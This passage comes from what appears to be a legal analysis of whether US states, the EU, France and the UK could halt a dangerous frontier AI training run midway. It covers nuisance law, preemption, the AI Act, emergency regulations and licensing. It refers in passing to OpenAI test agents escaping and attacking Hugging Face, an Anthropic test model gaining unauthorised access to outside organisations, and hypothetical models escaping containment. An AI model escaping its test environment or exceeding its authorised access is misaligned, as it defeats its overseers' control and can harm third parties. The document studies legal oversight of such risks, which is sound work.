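Public nuisance is more flexible, because even an otherwise lawful business can be a nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, when they knew it was dangerous. Other courts have resisted such uses of nuisance law. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not want nuisance law to replace product regulation.

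A judge would also need evidence that harm was likely. California can point to real attacks and a long list of losses of control at OpenAI, but in the Texas company's case the only evidence is its test results. Courts sometimes stop a nuisance before it begins, but they usually require that harm be highly probable. A model that could attack a power grid may not meet that standard while it is locked in a building.

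Finally, the order should go no further than is needed to correct the wrong. If a company has tested its agents carelessly, the natural remedy is to make it test them properly. To get a full halt, the plaintiff would have to show that no lesser order would work, perhaps because the company could not contain the model at all. This would be hard to prove, though easier if the company's own safety team agreed.

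If a California judge ordered a halt, the order could stay in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a party to do something, but not one that forbids conduct. OpenAI might therefore be able to delay an order to install a monitoring system more easily than an order to stop training.

### Preemption and the 1983 nuclear case

A company facing a state order would probably argue preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It can happen in three ways:

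- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that it overrides state law.
- Field preemption: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room.
- Conflict preemption: nobody could obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The lack of a federal law on training helps the state because its order has little to conflict with. The company could cite ECRA's goal of keeping American leadership in technology, but halting one run in Texas would not stop BIS from controlling exports. The White House's preference for voluntary cooperation would not help the company much either, because the Supreme Court said in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that the priorities of federal officials do not displace state law.

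A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress has given it that authority. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) finds no such authority over AI at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies.

A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court in September, finding that complete preemption did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Complete preemption is a narrow doctrine that turns certain state claims into federal ones. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defence.

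The states would be in a weaker position if Congress required AI models to be licensed for safety, as nuclear reactors are. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their high-level waste. Two utilities argued that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the ban. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that radiation safety was for the federal government to regulate and that a ban based on safety would be invalid. But the Act left the economics of power plants to the states. California had explained that without a disposal site, waste might pile up and force reactors to close, leaving customers to pay for the lost electricity. The Court accepted this explanation, declined to search for the legislators' real motive, and upheld the ban.

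Today, a state could openly give safety as its reason for halting a training run. If Congress took over AI safety and left no room for state rules, the same order might survive only if the state gave a different reason, such as electricity, water or land use. Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025), for example, requires new data centres that use at least 75 megawatts to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in a power emergency. The Texas cluster uses about 140 megawatts. But a different stated reason would not always save an order, because in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes* (1992) the Supreme Court looked at a state law's effects as well as its stated purpose. A court would recognise an electricity rule that applied to only one dangerous model as a safety rule.

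### The commerce and foreign affairs arguments

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have held that this also limits state laws, even where Congress has not acted, under a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws violate this doctrine by burdening the national market too heavily.

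In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) thinks the dormant Commerce Clause argument is unlikely to defeat laws like the RAISE Act. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the farms were in other states. Bullock reads the case as generally confining the doctrine to laws that favour a state's own businesses. The firm prefers *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which also forbids burdens on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Bullock notes that *Pike* concerned the packing of cantaloupes, and that the Court expressly distinguished safety laws.

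Bullock's conclusion is persuasive for laws that require companies to publish documents, but a halt is a much heavier burden, and six justices in *Ross* still supported some form of the *Pike* test. A Texas order to halt a dangerous run in Texas should still survive, because the state has a strong interest in safety and the order doesn't favor local companies over outsiders. A California order against the same run would be much more vulnerable because it would directly control work in another state.

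The foreign affairs argument is that AI development is part of a contest with China, which only the federal government should manage. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), when it struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. But that law interfered with agreements the President had made with foreign governments, whereas a halt in Texas does not concern any foreign government. If competition with China were enough to block state action, states could hardly regulate chip factories or power stations either. The argument would be stronger if the United States signed an AI treaty that the state order contradicted.

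### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Bullock explains that it preempts none of them, because a President generally can't do that alone. Under the order, the Justice Department is to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the FCC is to consider a federal disclosure standard. A leaked draft had criticised SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic AI risk as speculative. The signed version omitted both passages, but Bullock still expected the administration to target SB 53.

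The order's most effective threat may be financial. It directs the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold certain broadband grants from the states that have them. More than $21 billion was at stake nationwide. The states could sue, and in November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island rejected similar conditions that tied transport grants to immigration enforcement. But a poor rural state might drop an AI bill rather than wait years for its money. The order could therefore discourage a state from creating a power to halt training, even though it could not cancel an existing one.

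Congress could override state laws directly. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate weakened it to a condition on extra broadband money, then removed it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which would have prevented a state from halting training.

None of the three leading proposals on frontier AI would now override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), although each would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. The three include the revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Democrats also won control of Congress in November, as Swenson notes, and many of them want more AI regulation, so a broad ban on state laws looks less likely than it did in March.

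### Moving the run to another state

A company that expected a state order might continue the run somewhere else. It could send a ten-terabyte checkpoint over a ten-gigabit connection in a little over two hours, but the chips would be harder to replace. Moving 100,000 of them could take months, and few cloud providers could supply that many at short notice. With half as many chips, the remaining 56 days of work would take 112 days.

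Whether the move would succeed legally depends on the kind of order. A governor's disaster order applies only in Texas, so the company could escape it by training in Oklahoma. An injunction binds the company, so a Texas judge could order it not to resume the run anywhere, or not to send the checkpoint out of the building, and could punish disobedience as contempt. The company might object that Texas was regulating activity in Oklahoma, but the judge would have a good answer if the order was needed to stop harm to Texans. Courts in other states must generally recognise a final judgment, though not a temporary injunction.

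California has an advantage over other states because several leading developers are based there. OpenAI's principal place of business is San Francisco, according to the Florida Attorney General, so California judges have authority over it even when its chips are in Texas. They have no authority over the company in the standard case, because it does no business in California.

A large state could also ban the sale of models trained in defiance of a halt, much as California did with pork. Like a federal release ban, this would deter only companies that wanted customers. Sending the checkpoint to a data centre abroad would be an export, and BIS could require a licence.

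## European Union law and models not yet on the market

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, already covers frontier models. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office. But most of those rules apply only once a company places a model on the market, which means making it available in the Union for the first time. If the Texas run took place in France, the Commission probably could not stop it on day 60.

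### Which models the AI Act covers

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever those companies are. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts access through downloads, cloud services, apps and programming interfaces as placing on the market. Whether the Act applies therefore depends much more on where the customers are than on where the data centre is. It covers a model trained in Texas and sold in Paris more clearly than a model trained in the EU that has not been placed on the market.

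Two exclusions protect research. The first, Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A model built only to study how neural networks learn would qualify, but one that its developer hopes to sell would not.

Article 2(8) is broader. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market, even if the company's purpose is commercial. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended much of the Act but left both exclusions unchanged.

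### Models used only inside the company

A company can use a model long before it sells it. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public release. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act applies to such use.

The difficulty arises because the Act distinguishes between models and AI systems. A system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as an interface. A company can bring a system under the Act by putting it into service "for own use in the Union", but the Act has no equivalent phrase for models.

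Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, partly fills this gap by treating a model as placed on the market when a company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that exception does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

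The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, which the standard run would pass after about 28 hours. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects this threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumes" suggests. If the company gave its accountants an assistant that ran on the day-60 checkpoint, the Commission could argue that the company had placed the model on the market.

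The company would answer that use by its own accountants does not put the model on the market. It could add that recitals are not binding and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions, as the EU's Court of Justice said in *Nilsson* (1998). I expect a court would take that answer seriously.

 

Recital 97 also excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping. Oddly, a company that uses an unfinished model to speed up its own AI research, the danger that Wasil and colleagues described, therefore has a better claim to be outside the Act than one that uses it for bookkeeping. Pistillo would read the research exclusion narrowly, so that internal use falls under the Act unless the company developed and deployed the system for scientific research alone, which would rarely be true of a general model. But even Pistillo accepts that research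 and testing before any internal use are arguably outside the Act.

### Duties that begin during training

Some of the Act's duties make little sense unless they start before a model is released. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. According to Recital 112, developers can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold, because they reserve computing power in advance.

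Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and includes the developer's later work on the same model. Developers are expected to estimate the total computation used in training before the run starts. Companies with systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks throughout the life cycle.

If the French company planned to sell its model in the Union, it should therefore have notified the Commission by day 14. The Commission would know on day 60 that the run existed, while a US official could not count on having that information.

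This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). One reading is that a company that releases a model must show that it managed the risks during training, but the Commission cannot intervene before release. That respects the exclusion but makes early notification almost pointless. Another reading is that the duties begin with training for any company that intends to release the model. That gives Article 52 a purpose, which EU courts usually try to do, but it greatly narrows the exclusion. The most defensible position may be that the specific duty to notify applies before release and the Commission's wider powers do not. The guidelines cannot settle this, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

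Neither solution covers a company that never intends to release its model. The table shows how the Act would probably apply to a model as large as the one in the standard case.

| What the French company does | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model that it will never use or release | Almost certainly not |
| Trains a model that it plans to release in the Union | Disputed, though it should probably notify the Commission |
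| Uses an unreleased model only for its own AI research | Disputed, with a good argument that it does not |
| Uses an unreleased model for its accounts | Arguably |
| Uses an unreleased model to run a service for customers | Yes, on the Commission's view |

A voluntary code of practice comes closer to requiring companies to stop development. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to "only proceed with the development" of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable (quoted in Pistillo). A signatory that found on day 60 that its model was too dangerous would have to stop to keep its commitment. But companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and can decline to sign.

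### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can require documents and information (Article 91). The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and demand access to the model, including its source code (Article 92). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

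Article 93 is where a power to stop training would have to be. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the current text, under which the Commission may request that a company:

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the Union;
- "implement mitigation measures", if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk;
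- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The legal term is "request", but a company that refuses can be fined. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only to a model that the company is supplying to others, so they would not affect the French training run.

The phrase "mitigation measures" gives the Commission a more promising argument, because a pause in training could reduce a risk. The Commission could add that a model's life cycle begins with training, so mitigation must be possible then too. The company would reply that the legislators listed the most drastic measures separately and did not include a halt to training. It could also argue that an unreleased model has no value chain yet, and that the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to dangers that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

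The company has the stronger argument in the standard case. The Commission would have a much stronger argument against a developer that was still training a model it already sold in Europe. If an evaluation found that the newest version could escape its test environment, a request to pause training until the developer had secured that environment would look like ordinary mitigation.

Even a valid request might not stop the French company. If the company has no revenue, the maximum fine is €15 million, roughly what the cluster costs to run for three or four days. Article 101 does not provide for daily penalties that accumulate until the company complies.

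The AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems that companies build on their own models. Under the European Union's July amendments, it can inspect premises, seal them for as long as an inspection requires, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company disobeys. The amendments also give it the corrective powers in Article 16(3) of the Union's market surveillance regulation, which include having a product destroyed or made inoperable. If the French company used its unfinished model in an internal system, the AI Office might try to have that system disabled, though this would not stop the training run. It would first need to show that the system broke a rule, and most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

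One of those delayed rules requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar for the person overseeing the system. The rule gives officials no authority to press it. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

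The research exclusion is facing its first test in the AI Office's inquiries into two incidents. One is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped test agents, and the other is an incident last summer in which an Anthropic model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

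Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said on October 14 that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. On October 9, the Commission had convened its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss loss of control and self-improving AI systems. The panel can issue an alert about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation under Article 92.

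Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers object that the Act excludes testing.

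Whether Article 2(8) protects the companies depends largely on which models escaped. It covers testing only before a model reaches the market, so it is no defence if the model was already on sale in the Union. If the model was a newer version of one on sale, the Commission could cite its guidelines and argue that both versions belong to one life cycle. The companies would have the strongest defence if the model was entirely new and nobody outside them had used it.

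The Commission could also argue that an agent loose on the internet is being tested "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and these tests were supposed to stay inside one. OpenAI could also object that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on August 2. However, the duty to manage systemic risk had applied since August 2025, and any failure that continued past August 2 would be easier to punish.

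If the Commission wins, it will have shown that a company selling models in Europe must also test its models safely. That would extend the Act's reach, but it would not help much against the French company in the standard case, which has no model on the market to connect to its training run.

### What the Union has the power to legislate on

The Union could amend the AI Act, but only within the powers its member states have given it in the treaties. The Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Union to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly.

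Article 114 does not give the Union a general power to prevent harm. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising partly because it covered advertising on café ashtrays and parasols, which had little to do with trade between countries. A company could argue that a model it never sells has little to do with trade either. But in 2014 the Court upheld a law under Article 114 that let an EU agency ban short selling in an emergency, including by orders that bind individual traders. If France required a licence for large training runs and Germany did not, developers would have a reason to move. The Union could then plausibly use Article 114 to harmonise the rules and let the AI Office enforce them.

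National security also limits what the Union can do, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves it as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Union could still act against a model because it endangers the public, which is a routine ground for action under product safety law. Its legal case for a halt would be weaker if the reason were that a hostile state was trying to steal the weights.

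In an emergency, the Council, where national ministers meet, can act under Article 122 without a vote in the European Parliament. In 2022 it adopted a plan to cut gas consumption 16 days after the Commission proposed it. At that speed, a measure proposed on day 60 would take effect on about day 76. But Article 122 covers measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when supplies run short. A model that might attack power stations threatens the energy supply, as many other things do, but the Council would be stretching an article about economic solidarity if it used it to stop one company's computation.

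The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) also rests partly on Article 114. It is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving in a crisis, so it is a poor basis for an order to stop AI training.

### What France could do

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 controls exports of items with both civil and military uses, and national authorities issue the licences. An export usually means sending something out of the Union's customs territory, including electronically, so a French company could normally send a model checkpoint to Germany without a licence. The regulation has no general equivalent of the US deemed-export rule, although it can restrict weapons-related technical help to visiting foreigners.

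Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state control exports of unlisted items for reasons of public security. France used it in February 2024 for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and could do the same for model weights. A company could comply by not exporting the weights, and could still continue training the model.

French domestic law comes closer to a power to halt training. Article L2215-1 of the code on local government applies in an emergency, when there is an actual or foreseeable threat to public safety and a prefect's ordinary means are not enough. The prefect, who represents the state in each department, may then requisition property and services and order "any useful measure" until the threat has passed. The law does not require a product on the market, and because it covers foreseeable threats, it is easier to use on day 60 than the Texas governor's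 power, which requires an imminent threat.

The prefect would have to show that a halt was necessary and proportionate. The company could ask an administrative judge for urgent protection of its freedom to do business, and the judge is supposed to rule within 48 hours. In 2010 a court suspended a prefect's order requisitioning nearly all the striking staff of the Grandpuits oil refinery, and the prefect replaced it with a narrower one. A two-week pause while experts examined the model would be easier to defend than an open-ended ban. The prefect's main problem would be proving that an attack was foreseeable, since a judge might not accept test results alone as evidence.

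Environmental law is a less convincing basis for stopping training. Large data centres often need permits for their generators and cooling equipment, and a minister can suspend a permitted site if it poses dangers that were unknown when it opened. The company would object that this law is about fuel and refrigerants, and a French court can annul an order if an official used a power for something other than its intended purpose.

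The company would also argue that EU law prevents France from acting at all. Recital 1 of the European Union's AI Act describes the Act as preventing member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act allows it. France could not settle the matter by calling the halt a national security measure, because the Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that this label does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. France's better answer is Article 2(8), the exclusion that keeps the Commission from intervening in the training run. If the Act does not apply to development before a model reaches the market, it is hard to see how it could stop France from regulating that development, including by having the prefect halt the run.

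## United Kingdom powers that could stop training

Suppose a British company with British staff and owners does the standard run in Yorkshire instead of Texas, on chips it owns. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, ministers can make temporary laws that forbid "specified activities", which could include training. Ministers would not need an export, the foreign threat that IEEPA requires, or the sale that triggers most of the EU's AI Act. But no government used this power in the Act's first twenty years, not even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

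Three other statutes also let officials stop private activity on grounds of safety or security. The table applies all four to the Yorkshire company.

| Statute | Trigger | What officials can stop | Who decides | The run on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency that has begun or is about to | Almost any activity | Ministers, then both Houses of Parliament | Arguably covered |
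| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Someone gains control of a company or asset, which creates a security risk | The deal, or conduct that creates the risk | A Secretary of State (a senior minister) | Covered only on a strained reading |
| Export Control Act 2002 | Technology or technical help goes abroad, or is meant for use there | The transfer or the help | A Secretary of State | Not covered |
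| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Work that risks serious personal injury | The work, until the company removes the risk | An inspector | Arguably covered if the model might escape |

### Emergency regulations

The 2004 Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries and the disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services, so an attack on power stations would clearly qualify.

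Section 21 adds three conditions. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The new rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and the need for them must be urgent.

Whether an expected danger qualifies depends on what counts as the emergency. The company would say the emergency is the attack, and that no attack is about to occur while the model is locked in a building. Ministers would reply that a "situation" which "threatens" damage is enough, and that the situation began when the company created a model able to attack the grid. The ministers' reading fits the wording, but a court would still want evidence that the harm was more than conceivable. Test results showing only what the model could do might not be enough. The ministers' case would be much stronger if the model had already broken out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

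Ministers would find it harder to show urgency. In March 2020 Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after ministers introduced it. The Yorkshire run has 56 days left, so the company could argue that Parliament has time to pass a law. Ministers would answer that the model might escape even in six days. That risk supports using emergency regulations to halt the run for a week or two while Parliament debates a bill, but gives little support for relying on them until the danger has gone.

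The regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, with a few exceptions, and the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the Act's list of purposes is not exhaustive. Ministers could therefore forbid the company from continuing the main run, improving the day-60 checkpoint by other means, or using it for research. They could also confiscate the weights or, if the company rented its chips, order the cloud provider to switch them off.

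The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations must begin with a statement describing the emergency and declaring that the measures are "in due proportion" to it and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they last at most 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Regulations made on day 60 could last until the end of day 89, and a second set until the end of day 119.

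The company could challenge the regulations in court on human rights grounds. The Human Rights Act 1998 treats them as secondary legislation, which judges can strike down on those grounds, unlike an Act of Parliament. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property and free expression but allows proportionate restrictions on both for public safety, so ministers would face a less demanding free-speech test than American officials might under the First Amendment. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is only three months, so confiscation might be a more effective threat.

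### Acquisitions and exports

The National Security and Investment Act lets a minister "call in" a deal for review and then block it or attach conditions. Unlike many investment laws, it applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. It also covers assets, including software and ideas. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

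The Yorkshire company bought 100,000 chips, though it has not sold anything. Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, so a minister could try to call in that purchase and order the company not to use the chips for training. The Act lets a minister call in a purchase up to five years after it happens, but only within six months of learning about it. A temporary order could keep the situation unchanged during the review.

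This argument is ingenious but probably too broad. The risk has to arise from the acquisition, but here it arises from what the company later did with ordinary equipment. If that were enough, ministers could regulate almost anything a business does with a machine it has bought. The government's policy has been to call in asset purchases only rarely. A foreign investor who took more than 25% of the company would give ministers a conventional case, but the natural remedy would be to limit that investor's influence or access to the weights.

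The Export Control Act offers less power to stop training. It covers technology sent abroad, technology passed to someone inside Britain if the sender has reason to believe it may be used abroad, and technical assistance with a similar foreign connection. Britain has no general equivalent of the US deemed-export rule, so foreign engineers could usually keep working on a training run. The Act would affect a company with no foreign staff even less.

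### Prohibition notices

Section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act lets a health and safety inspector serve a prohibition notice if they believe that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The notice can take effect immediately and forbids the activity until the company has fixed the problem. Ignoring a notice can lead to two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

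Under section 3, employers owe duties to the public as well as to their staff. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), prosecutors accused the museum of letting dangerous bacteria grow in its cooling towers. The Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone outside had inhaled the bacteria. An inspector could similarly argue that if an unfinished model might escape during training and disable a hospital, the company is exposing the public to a risk before releasing it.

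The company would object that bacteria make people ill directly, whereas a model would have to escape, find a vulnerable system and damage it badly enough to hurt someone. No court appears to have applied section 22 to such a chain of events. The case for a prohibition notice is weaker still if the model is dangerous only when a customer uses it, because the company can remove that risk by not releasing it. A notice is therefore best suited to cases where the model is poorly contained. It might require the company to disconnect the cluster from the internet, after which training could resume.

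The company could appeal to an employment tribunal within 21 days, but the notice would stay in force unless the tribunal suspended it. In *HM Inspector v Chevron North Sea* (2018), the Supreme Court allowed tribunals to consider evidence that emerged after the inspector's visit. The tribunal might therefore overturn the notice if new tests showed that the model could not escape. An inspector would need expert help to judge those tests, since the Health and Safety Executive usually deals with factories, building sites and laboratories.

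### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on November 12, 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It would update the rules that require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that data centres above certain sizes would count as essential services. The threshold in the bill is 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for a data centre that a company runs only for itself, so the Yorkshire cluster, at about 140 megawatts, would qualify.

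Part 4 of the bill would let the Secretary of State issue national security directions to regulated organisations, according to a minister's speech in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) say the directions are for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". Ministers could therefore direct the Yorkshire company, but they would struggle to justify halting training under a bill about keeping computer systems secure, because the company's systems may be working perfectly while they produce a dangerous model. A direction would make more sense if a foreign state were trying to steal the weights, although the obvious instruction then would be to improve security.

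In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Sobel (2026) proposed giving the Secretary of State an explicit power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs supported the proposal. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel the measures or award compensation. Data centres used for training would also need equipment to carry out a shutdown and would have to rehearse one.

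Despite that mention of training, the amendment would not stop the Yorkshire run. Its definition of an emergency requires an existing "security or operational compromise" of a relevant computer system. An AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre must have caused or contributed to that compromise, and the phrase covers only systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services. On day 60 nothing has been compromised, and nobody outside the company can use the model. The bill went to the Lords without the amendment, and peers were still calling for such a power in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

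The government's plans have concentrated on access and release. In September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). In October they said they would explore using the bill against loss of control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that if they cannot control the risks, "do not release the system", advice a company could follow while still finishing its training run.

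Days later the government tabled a clause that goes further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objects, fairly for a power this broad, that ministers introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament roughly one day to examine it. For the Yorkshire company, though, the clause has much the same gap as the EU's rules, because a company whose model is unfinished and has no users is not yet supplying anyone.

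### The AI Security Institute and the promised AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Britain relies on the AI Security Institute to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Ministers set it up in 2023 within a government department, without a statute. It has no legal power of its own to demand a model, enter a data centre or stop a training run, so it depends on companies' cooperation. It has also depended on the cooperation of the US government. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies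 outside the United States from frontier models, and that the institute had resumed its tests by October.

The institute can still influence ministers. On November 30 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter in which the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). In Yorkshire, a similar warning from the institute could persuade ministers to make emergency regulations, but the institute would first have to learn what the company was training.

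*Guardrails for growth*, a report published on November 18, 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach. These include having no statutory powers to gain access to models, no controls on training and internal use, and no "power to stop".

### Relying on emergency law

British ministers have a better legal basis for halting AI training than the American President does. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them prohibit activities by emergency regulation, whereas the President would need either a foreign threat, under IEEPA, or a strained reading of the word "allocate" in the Defense Production Act. Parliament can also end the emergency regulations more easily than Congress can end an IEEPA emergency.

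But nobody has decided in advance which test results would justify a halt, who would check them, or what the company would have to do before it could resume. Ministers would have to settle all this within days and defend their decisions as proportionate. Official guidance also discourages using the power. The Scottish Government describes emergency powers as a last resort and says "the presumption is against their use".

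The 30-day limit suits emergencies that usually pass, such as floods and fuel shortages. A checkpoint stays just as dangerous over time, so ministers would have to keep renewing the regulations on much the same evidence. Each renewal would be harder to call urgent, because Parliament would have had another month to pass an ordinary law.

Developers might also avoid Britain if ministers could stop their work without published criteria. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those figures cover model releases, so they are only weak evidence of where companies would train models.

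A more basic limit is that emergency regulations could stop only work done in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but if it trained a model on chips in the United States, staff in California could keep the run going.

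## Licences for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens

A licensing law forbids an activity until the person who wants to carry it out satisfies a regulator, whereas emergency law requires officials to justify stopping something that people are otherwise free to do. Congress has used licensing for nuclear reactors and for the pathogens most useful to terrorists. Neither scheme depends on an export, a foreigner or an emergency, and regulators have used both to stop work at American organisations for months at a time.

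### The ban on unlicensed reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful for "any person within the United States" to manufacture, possess or use a nuclear facility without a licence (section 2131 of title 42 of the U.S. Code). The U.S. Code's *Unauthorized dealings in special nuclear material* similarly bans owning or possessing plutonium or enriched uranium without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licences. A US utility with only US staff and owners needs one even if its reactor and fuel stay in Texas.

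Licence holders must accept inspection. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the operator must give them office space and prompt access. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

Section 2236 of the U.S. Code lets the NRC revoke a licence for any condition that would have justified refusing it. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, the NRC can take back the nuclear material, or enter the plant and run it, before going through the usual procedures.

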